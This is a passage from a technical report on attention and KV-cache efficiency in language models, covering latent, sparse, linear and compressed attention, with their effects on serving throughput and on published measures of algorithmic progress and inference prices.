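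This trade is worthwhile on a chip whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) compares how many operations each design performs per byte of cache. Multi-head attention performs about 1, and grouped-query attention performs about as many as there are heads in a group, which is 8 in the 80-layer model. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) gives a figure of 242 for latent attention in DeepSeek's models. The H800, the NVIDIA chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so the extra arithmetic adds almost no time on that chip.

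The H20-3e, another NVIDIA chip, has more bandwidth but much less arithmetic capacity, at 31 operations per byte. Arithmetic limits latent attention on this chip, so a smaller cache no longer makes it faster. Meng and Pan altered a DeepSeek model so that groups of heads could share rebuilt keys and values, which lets the same weights run as either grouped-query or latent attention. On eight H20-3e chips, the grouped version produced 22–35% more tokens per second than the latent version with the same number of simultaneous users.

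Part of that gain comes from how the chips divide the work. Every head needs the whole latent vector, so if engineers split the heads across eight chips, each chip must hold a full copy. In the 80-layer model that would take 92 kilobytes per token on each chip, more than twice the 41 kilobytes for grouped-query attention with eight groups. Engineers can avoid the copies by assigning different users to different chips, but then some chips may sit idle while others finish long texts. Zadouri and his colleagues instead split the latent vector itself across chips, which doubled the throughput of a large DeepSeek model in some serving tests. The benefit of a small cache also depends on how well the software uses it. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's cache is 2.7 to 4.7 times smaller than those of some grouped-query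 models, but could not measure a benefit because of problems with the implementation.

### Whether latent attention costs quality

The DeepSeek-V3 report describes latent attention as comparable in quality to multi-head attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls it better. A check from outside the company comes from Zadouri and his colleagues, who trained models of four sizes on 25 to 50 billion tokens of educational web text and measured perplexity on text from the same collection.

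| Parameters | Multi-head | Multi-query | Grouped-query, 4 groups | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 million | 16.72 | 16.97 | 16.58 | 16.32 |
| 433 million | 12.98 | 13.07 | 12.92 | 12.56 |
| 876 million | 11.50 | 11.41 | 11.34 | 11.36 |
| 1.47 billion | 10.31 | not given | 10.20 | 10.26 |

Multi-head attention has the largest cache but did not perform best at any size. Latent attention had a clear lead at the two smaller sizes and was slightly behind grouped-query attention at the two larger ones. In the largest models, latent attention averaged 59.1% on a set of standard tests, compared with 60.1% for multi-head attention and 60.2% for grouped-query attention. These differences are small, and the experiment can't settle which method is best at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But the results show no sign that a larger cache makes a model learn more.

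In tests for GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, latent attention with 576 stored numbers per layer at first did worse than eight-group attention with 2,048, the GLM-5 Team reports in *GLM-5* (2026). This happened because the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, treated the up-projection matrices of all the heads as one block. The gap closed when the team made it handle each head's matrix separately. The team also made each head a third wider and used a third fewer heads, which reduced the arithmetic in decode without changing the amount needed for training.

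Latent attention could also save some training compute. Geens and Verhelst calculate that an attention layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 174 million weights, and that multi-head attention with the same number and size of heads would need 470 million. If the larger layer learned no more, latent attention would make training more efficient. But a developer restricted to multi-head attention would probably choose fewer or smaller heads, and the results of Zadouri and his colleagues suggest that the gain over a sensible alternative is close to zero.

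Developers can also convert existing models to latent attention, with far less than the 5% of original training that Ainslie and his colleagues used. In *MLAfication*, Wang, Xie and Ji (2026) start from the trained weights, find the compressed matrices that best reproduce the old keys and values, and then train only the altered parts to imitate the original model. Qwen2.5-7B was originally trained on 18 trillion tokens, and they converted it using at most 1.2 billion. Compared with a model that had the same extra training but kept its old attention, its average score on six tests was 0.5 points lower with a 44% smaller cache and 3.75 points lower with an 81% smaller one. A converted 30-billion-parameter model served up to 5.35 times as many tokens per second. AI researchers with fixed hardware could therefore benefit from such an idea without waiting for a new training run, if they accept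 some loss of quality.

Test scores may understate that loss. When Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 without retraining, its average score on eight tests barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text nearly doubled, from 3.21 to 6.05. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that would matter in a long task.

### Serving a trillion-parameter model

The value of a smaller cache depends on what else the chips have to do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this in detail for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters and latent attention. It estimates how many tokens the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025, these chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

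Epoch AI takes the time for each stage of inference to be the larger of compute time and bandwidth time, because chips can calculate and fetch data simultaneously. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same rule and ignores the cache in its simplest case, which assumes short texts. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 GB200 chips reads 500 gigabytes of weights for each decode step, plus about 265 megabytes of cache per user, with users averaging 8,500 tokens of text. At 576 terabytes a second, reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and each user adds about half a microsecond. Latent attention roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic by Epoch AI's count, or triples it if the count includes the position keys, but bandwidth still limits decode.

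Prefill is limited by arithmetic and takes about a millisecond for each user with an 8,000-token prompt. The rack can therefore use its spare arithmetic capacity during one group's decode to process the next group's prompts. Each additional user increases the total tokens per second, because the rack has to read the weights anyway, until arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users.

Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI compared the predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The predictions fit best when they assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if every request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The figure falls to 6 billion with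 25,000 input tokens and 500 million with 128,000.

Making inputs 16 times as long thus reduces capacity 40-fold, only partly because of the cache. The chips must also process 16 times as many input tokens, and the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length. At 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users per rack, down from 870.

### What half the cache is worth

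Epoch AI does not work out the effect of a smaller cache, but its figures make this easy to calculate for decode. If *B* users share a rack and each has *k* gigabytes of cache, the rack reads 500 + *B* × *k* gigabytes per step. Halving the cache makes memory traffic faster by a factor of

(500 + B × k) / (500 + B × k/2)

At an average of 8,500 tokens, *k* is 0.265. At 128,500 tokens it is about 4.0.

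| Users per rack | Speed-up at 8,500 tokens | Speed-up at 128,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 800 | 1.17 | 1.76 |
| 3,000 | 1.44 | 1.92 |

Halving the caches nearly doubles the speed when the rack serves many users with long texts, because it then spends most of its time reading caches. With short texts or few users, it spends most of its time reading weights, so the cache hardly matters. The 3,000-user figure for short texts is unrealistic because arithmetic would already limit the speed. For long texts, 800 users is plausible if the rack does nothing but decode. With the calibrated bandwidth and delay, it could serve about 900 users at 35 tokens a second each, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes. Halving each user's cache would raise that to about 1,800 users.

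This calculation counts only memory traffic in decode. If every user sent a new 128,000-token prompt for each answer and the same rack processed it, prefill would be the bottleneck, and a smaller cache would increase total output only a little. The saving is more useful when separate chips handle prefill or when the text is already in the cache. The text is often already cached for AI agents, since each step adds a little to a long history, and the system can avoid repeating the prefill if it has enough memory to keep that history.

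Measurements with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with latent attention, show both effects. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a method that stores the latent vectors in 4 bits per number instead of 8. With separate chips for prefill and decode, each GPU produced 27% more tokens on average in one benchmark and 40% more in a test with long reasoning outputs, at the same speed per user. The largest gain was 2.3-fold. The method also does the attention arithmetic in 4 bits, so the smaller cache accounts for only part of these gains. In a test with agents, the system could keep more histories in memory, and the wait for the first token (at the 90th percentile) was up to 3.5 times shorter.

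## Sparse attention, linear layers and cache compression: reading less of the past

Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention store fewer numbers for each token, but the model still reads every stored token each time it produces a new one. Other methods let the model skip most of the earlier text, merge it into summaries, or delete it.

These methods differ in how far they reduce the bytes stored, the bytes read per new token and the attention FLOP.

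| Method | Bytes stored | Bytes read per new token | Attention FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a few tokens to read | slightly more | far fewer | far fewer |
| Merging neighbouring tokens | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Fixed-size state or sliding window in most layers | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Fewer bits per number | fewer | fewer | same number |
| Deleting tokens | fewer | fewer | fewer in decode, often the same in prefill |

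### Native Sparse Attention

In sparse attention, each query uses only a small part of the earlier text, which the model must find without comparing the query with every token. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and two universities, does this with summaries. A small learned network compresses each run of 32 tokens into one key and value, with a new run starting every 16 tokens. The query attends to all of these summaries, and the model uses the resulting weights to pick 16 blocks of 64 tokens to read in full, always including the first block and two recent ones. It also reads the last 512 tokens, then uses learned weights to combine the results from the summaries, the selected blocks and the recent tokens.

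For a text of 65,536 tokens, the model reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. That is 5,632 entries, or 11.6 times fewer than full attention reads. At 8,192 tokens, it reads only 4 times fewer. The cache itself doesn't shrink, because a later query might need any of the blocks.

Yuan and his colleagues expect decode attention to speed up by about the same factor of 11.6, since memory bandwidth limits it. They calculated this from memory traffic, but they measured the speed of the training kernels, which at 65,536 tokens were up to 9 times faster than FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 6 times faster in the backward pass.

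They also trained two models of 27 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model had a lower training loss. It also had a higher average score on nine general tests (0.456 against 0.443) and on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs (0.469 against 0.437).

Sparse attention can therefore also improve training efficiency. By a rough count from this model's dimensions, full attention accounts for about 45% of the arithmetic on 8,192-token texts, and the sparse version reduces the total by about a quarter. If the loss is no higher, compute efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.35. The gain would be smaller for a model that uses more parameters per token, because attention would be a smaller share of the arithmetic.

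### Adding a selector to a finished model

DeepSeek later added a different selector to a model that it had already trained with latent attention. As DeepSeek (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

I_ts = Σ_j w_tj × max(0, q_tj · k_s)

The indexer has its own queries, keys and weights, but only a few heads, and it can run in 8-bit arithmetic. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens.

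The ordinary training loss can't train the indexer directly, because choosing the top 2,048 tokens is a yes-or-no step with no gradient. DeepSeek instead kept the rest of the model fixed for the first 2.1 billion tokens and trained the indexer to match full attention's weights, summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens.

The experimental version of V3.2 did about as well as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. Users of ChatbotArena, who vote on anonymous answers, rated the two almost equally, and V3.2 scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The selector was the only change to the architecture and DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy for both, so the comparison mostly isolates the selector's effect. The extra 944 billion training tokens could still have hidden a small loss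 in quality.

For each new token, the indexer scores every earlier token, so its work still grows with the square of the text length. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that each layer repeats this scan, which becomes a significant part of the attention cost in long texts. V3.2 also keeps the entire cache, along with the indexer's keys, so it reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage.

### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

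V4 shortens the cache too. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which mostly alternate. Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight neighbouring tokens, so successive entries overlap, and the model learns how to set the weights. An indexer then selects which entries to read. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. In both kinds of layer, each entry serves as key and value for all heads, and the model also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

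*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the layer settings for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. These settings imply the following for a text of one million tokens.

| | Compressed sparse layers | Heavily compressed layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 21 | 20 |
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries stored per layer | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries read by attention per layer | 512 | about 7,800 |

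*The last 128 tokens and the indexer's keys are extra.*

About 97% of the entries are in the compressed sparse layers, where each query reads only 0.2% of them. *LeanSparse* (2026) therefore moves these entries to the host computer's memory and leaves only the indexer's keys on the GPU. This reduces storage on the GPU without discarding anything further.

At one million tokens of context, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, the larger model, needs 27% of the FLOP per new token and 10% of the cache of V3.2. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common 16-bit design with eight key-value heads.

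Some of this reduction comes from sources other than attention. V4-Flash also uses fewer parameters per token, and the FLOP figures give less weight to low-precision operations. Storing most of each cache entry in 8 bits nearly halves the cache by itself. V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2, so its figures are better evidence of the attention design's effect.

The effect on quality is harder to isolate. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, but DeepSeek had also changed the training data, the optimiser and the connections between layers. Raschka makes this point about the efficiency figures too, and notes that merging tokens loses some of their detail. The results show that V4 as a whole is better, but compression may still have made it somewhat worse than it would have been otherwise.

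*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the next model, which reuses cache entries across layers. Some layers build their own entries, some reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection from them, and some reuse both the entries and the selection. Together with 4-bit storage, this reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million tokens take up 0.89 gigabytes. Increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter.

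V4.1-Flash also cuts prefill computation, by nearly half according to DeepSeek. The upper 20 of its 40 layers compute their main cache entries from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half of the model. The model performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it has almost twice as many parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

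### Fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. If a layer drops softmax and weights each earlier value by the plain product of query and key, its output is

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running state *S*, and update it with each new token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

In a head of dimension 128, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The size of the state and the arithmetic per token stay constant however long the text is.

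The drawback is limited memory. The state can return a stored value without error if its key is at right angles to all the others, but in 128 dimensions at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, stored values start to mix. Newer designs use gates to fade or overwrite old content, and developers usually keep some layers of full attention for exact recall. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next have three linear layers for every full one, which makes the part of the cache that grows with the text about 75% smaller than if every layer used full attention.

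Sliding-window hybrids are simpler. Most layers attend only to the most recent tokens, perhaps 128, and a few attend to all earlier tokens. Information from further back can reach a windowed layer only through the full-attention layers or intermediate tokens.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, built its Text-01 model mostly from linear layers but went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Haohai Sun, M2's head of pre-training, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time. At larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where the model must find one fact before it can look for the next. The team made new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they couldn't be sure that those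 tests would predict performance in still larger models.

Sun also cites practical problems. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, and engineers still had to make it work with prefix caching (reusing stored work when requests begin with the same text) and speculative decoding (drafting several tokens with little compute, then checking them together). In theory, linear attention uses less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but immature software can prevent those savings in practice.

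MiniMax also tried to convert M2 into a sliding-window hybrid, with further training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
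| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from reference material | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing software bugs, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Telecoms customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The agent results are mixed, but most of the large losses are on tasks with long inputs, where the hybrid also saves the most memory. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would miss these losses and conclude that the hybrid saved memory without hurting performance.

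Sun suspects, however, that part of the trouble came from converting an existing model. Some heads learn early in training to search the whole text, and later training can hardly move that ability elsewhere. Xiaomi had better results with a 128-token window, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi's hybrid matched or beat full attention on general tests and surpassed it on hard reasoning. But it needed a learned bias that lets a head give little weight to every token in its window, and it did noticeably worse without it. MiniMax had tried a related fix, adding special tokens to absorb unwanted attention, but Sun says this was not the issue in MiniMax's case.

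There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with multi-hop reasoning. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) analyzes a block that combines fixed-state layers with one attention layer. To chain lookups, the block needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the text length. This also holds when the attention layer reads only a few selected entries. If the block can query the same cache several times, the problem disappears for chains with no more steps than queries. The proof covers worst cases for a single block, and real models stack many, so it doesn't show how large the loss will be in practice.

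MiniMax has since adopted sparse attention for its M3 model. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), including Sun, keep the whole grouped-query cache but have each group of heads read only 16 blocks of 128 tokens. They trained two 109-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with sparse attention, and the loss curves were nearly indistinguishable. The sparse model scored higher on a 32,000-token retrieval test (77.5 against 75.0) and slightly lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (66.6 against 67.7).

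Lai and his colleagues converted a third model to sparse attention late in training. It scored 0.6 points below full attention on one 128,000-token test and 0.1 above it on another. They still list a gap in long-text retrieval as something to fix. On agent tasks, they measured only how well these models predicted the text, so the experiment doesn't settle whether sparse attention avoids the kind of failure that MiniMax found earlier.

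At a million tokens, sparse attention reduced attention FLOP by a factor of 28.4. On H800 chips, prefill was 14.2 times faster and decode 7.6 times faster. With index vectors of 128 numbers, which reproduce the 28.4 figure, the paper's compute formula implies that the selector does almost nine-tenths of the remaining attention arithmetic. The saving can't exceed 32-fold at any text length unless the selector also uses less compute.

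### Shrinking the cache after training

Developers can also compress the cache of a finished model. Quantizing it from 16 bits to 4 cuts the amount of data stored and read to a quarter. The number of operations stays the same, though some chips perform low-precision operations faster.

Unusually large numbers make this difficult. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If one number in a vector is 50 and the rest are around 1, evenly spaced levels from −50 to 50 are almost 7 apart, and the small numbers keep little more than their sign. TurboQuant, a method from Google researchers, first rotates the vector at random, which spreads the large number across the whole vector and allows much finer levels. DeepSeek instead trained V4.1-Flash with a low-precision cache so that the model could adapt, and reports "only marginal performance degradation" from 4-bit storage.

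Deleting tokens, or eviction, is riskier. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, but a later query may need one that it deleted. Yuan and colleagues compared H2O with methods that keep the whole cache and read only part of it. They applied each method to the same full-attention model without retraining, with a limit of 2,560 tokens per query.

| Method | Treatment of earlier tokens | Average score on LongBench |
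|---|---|---|
| Full attention | keeps and reads all | 0.437 |
| Exact-Top | keeps all, reads those with the highest attention scores | 0.423 |
| Quest | keeps all, reads blocks that seem relevant | 0.392 |
| H2O | deletes those with little attention so far | 0.303 |

On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents, H2O's score fell from 0.350 to 0.112. Exact-Top scored 0.321 with the same reading budget, so most of H2O's drop came from reading the wrong tokens rather than too few. But Exact-Top saves little computation because it must compute all the attention scores before choosing tokens. Yuan and his colleagues were promoting a competing method, and newer eviction methods may do better. Still, permanently deleting tokens is a particular problem for an agent that might return to an early file or result after many steps.

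Selecting tokens without retraining can work better when the selector is good. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) adds selection to the full-attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. At 512,000 tokens, the whole model ran prefill 2.3 to 2.4 times faster and decode 1.7 to 2.0 times faster. The attention layers themselves ran about four times faster during prefill, but the rest of the model took as long as before. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed close to its original scores on retrieval tests up to a million tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model's scores fell more when it had to find the right item among several similar ones.

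Measured speedups are also smaller than the reduction in tokens read, because selecting scattered tokens takes time. In *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026), a kernel that read 50 to 100 times fewer tokens was 5.5 to 20 times faster than a standard one on an H100, excluding the time spent choosing the tokens. With that time included, another method that read 100 times fewer tokens was only 2.8 times faster with grouped-query attention.

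Even these smaller gains can allow a more capable model to run in about the same time. The sparse 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 took about as long to process 512,000 tokens as the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, and it scored higher on the retrieval tests at every length.

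## What the published measures of algorithmic progress count

Forecasters usually take their rate of algorithmic progress from studies of training, which don't capture most of the savings from attention techniques. Price studies capture these savings but don't separate them from the effects of smaller models, better chips and competition between suppliers. The table shows whether each technique would raise the measured rate.

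| Measure | FlashAttention | Smaller KV cache | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP needed for a given loss | no | no | a little, if training texts are long |
| Price of a given test score, at the prices of the time | yes | yes | yes |
| Price of a given test score, with old and new models at today's prices | mostly no | yes | yes |
| Speed of one model on one type of chip | yes | only if it works on a finished model | only if it works on a finished model |
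| Capacity of the world's chips for a fixed workload | no | no | no |

### Compute needed for a given loss

Studies of training usually report a compute-equivalent gain, which is another name for the compute efficiency gain in the formula for effective compute. A gain of 2 means the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute.

A widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarise their result: from 2012 to 2023, efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose 2.83-fold a year, for a total gain of 22,000. (Over eleven full years, a gain of 22,000 is closer to 2.5-fold a year.)

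In data of this kind, an attention technique counts only if it lowers the loss or the recorded FLOP. FlashAttention does neither, and multi-query attention slightly raises the loss. Sparse attention reduces training arithmetic, but the recorded FLOP may not include this saving. Researchers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which leaves out the work of computing and applying attention scores.

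Gundlach and his colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with alternatives one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each attention or feed-forward step | rescaling afterwards | 1.87 |
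| AdamW optimiser | plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward network | GeLU network | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | under 1.05 |

When the team reverted four components together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate experiments, on attention or anything else, could therefore overstate the total.

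The gains from two larger changes grew with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which replaced a 2020 OpenAI rule that favoured larger models and less data. Gundlach and his colleagues found that the reducible part of the loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. Setting the two curves equal gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

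The extrapolation is to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, though the largest models used far more. At that scale, transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters and would have needed roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than the 2023 budget. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. The estimate from Ho and colleagues may also be too high. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for selection bias could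 reduce it by about a factor of ten, which would bring it close to 3,360.

A forecaster can learn little from this about attention savings. Gundlach and his colleagues tested no cache technique, and they give FlashAttention as an example of an advance that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. The period they cover ends in 2023, the year before DeepSeek introduced latent attention. They also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. By a rough count from the models' dimensions, attention scores account for a few per cent of the arithmetic at that length, so removing all of them would hardly change the result. By contrast, Native Sparse Attention removed about a quarter of the arithmetic on texts of 8,192 tokens.

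The rate also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. When a series of them is trained with more and more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the models remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. Attention savings also vary, but they depend more on the length of the text and the number of users than on the training budget. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, for example, halving the cache can speed up decode by anything from almost nothing to a factor of nearly two.

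The training figures are harder to apply to a software intelligence explosion because they depend on scale. The compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and part of the 2.1-fold gain came from that growth. That part may not continue in a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. The 2.1-fold rate also leaves out the memory that attention innovations save by shrinking the cache, although developers can get those savings on the chips they already have.

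### Small experiments with attention techniques

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago did include two attention techniques in their experiments, which *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes. They divided innovations into those that help at any scale, which they call compute-independent, and those that help only with large amounts of compute. They then tested several on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, measuring how much compute each saved in reaching a given loss.

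Multi-query attention produced no training gain (a factor of 1). FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding together produced a gain of about a factor of 3.5. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer itself at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

FlashAttention is an odd inclusion in a measure of this kind, because it does slightly more arithmetic than ordinary attention for the same loss, so its gain measured in FLOP can't be more than 1. It could have contributed to the 3.5 only if the team measured compute in chip time, and Josephson gives no separate figure for it. Gundlach and his colleagues cite gains of about 1.7 from the same experiments for components such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Two gains of 1.7 multiply to 2.9, which would leave about 1.2 for FlashAttention, but this is only a guess because gains don't reliably multiply.

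Josephson classes multi-query attention as compute-dependent because memory was not a major concern in the small models of 2019 but became one as models grew. This is hard to reconcile with Shazeer's results. His translation model had 211 million parameters, not many more than the Chicago group's model, and multi-query attention made it decode 12 times faster. At roughly the same model size, the technique therefore gives no gain in training but a 12-fold gain in decoding. Josephson acknowledges that the team tested only one small model, measured only loss and did not analyse inference-time techniques.

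Josephson also gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.79 million GPU hours, compared with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He credits latent attention, mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic. But mixture of experts lets DeepSeek-V3 use only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. Active parameters and GPU hours both differ by a factor of about 11. Mixture of experts could therefore explain the whole difference, so the comparison gives no evidence that latent attention reduced the GPU hours needed for training.

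### The price of a given level of performance

Token prices should reflect savings from more efficient attention, because a company that serves more tokens from the same chips can charge less for each. Published rates of price decline vary widely.

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching past milestones fell on six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest declines were recent, so they may not last. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a later Epoch AI report found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology.

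In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to separate technical progress from other causes. They used only open models, because any company can run one and sell access to it, so competition should keep the lowest price close to the cost of running the model. For each model, they took the cheapest provider's prices and combined those for input and output tokens in a ratio of three to one.

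One study grouped models by their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that the record-low price in each group fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8. Its regression, which adjusted for each model's score and included models that had never set a price record, gave a decline of only about 3-fold to 4-fold a year.

One published measure excludes hardware progress by comparing old and new models at mid-2025 prices, when all providers had access to current chips. This comparison probably excludes most of the gain from FlashAttention too. Providers can run old models with the FlashAttention kernel, so it lowers the price of both old and new models and has little effect on the price difference between them. Grouped-query attention does affect the difference, because developers have to build it into a model or retrain the model to use it.

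The same group later used historical prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived price lists from April 2024 onwards and calculated what each model had cost to run on a whole benchmark. They fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and β₂ is the rate at which prices change at a fixed score. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

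Prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year for tests of science and mathematics. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices, the team attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithmic progress. These prices reflect faster kernels, since a provider that installed one could charge less for an existing model.

| Estimate | Models | Allowance for hardware | Price decline per year |
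|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open and closed | none | 9 to 900 |
| *How Fast*, record-low prices | open | all at 2025 prices | 7 to 28 |
| *How Fast*, regression | open | all at 2025 prices | about 3 to 4 |
| *The Price of Progress*, overall | open and closed | none | 5 to 10 |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms | open | divided by hardware trend | about 3 |

*The Price of Progress* gives lower rates than Epoch AI partly because it measures the total cost of running a benchmark. A reasoning model may cost less per token but produce many more tokens, so the price per token can fall while the price per answer rises. The paper also uses almost ten times as many models per benchmark and leaves out the steep early declines of 2023.

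Its 3-fold rate is an average over very different cases. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate is based on just 21 price points and is too uncertain to rule out zero progress.

A 3-fold yearly decline in the cost of inference is similar to the usual estimates for training. This similarity fits Eth and Davidson's expectation that the two kinds of efficiency improve at roughly similar rates, and it is better evidence about language models than the image recognition data they cited. But the 3-fold figure doesn't isolate the contribution of attention innovations.

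### Why a price decline is not an attention gain

Many of the gains come from smaller models. *How Fast* divides progress into innovations that reduce the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token) and those that reduce the cost per parameter. Distillation and mixture of experts reduce active parameters, while KV caching and grouped-query attention reduce the cost per parameter.

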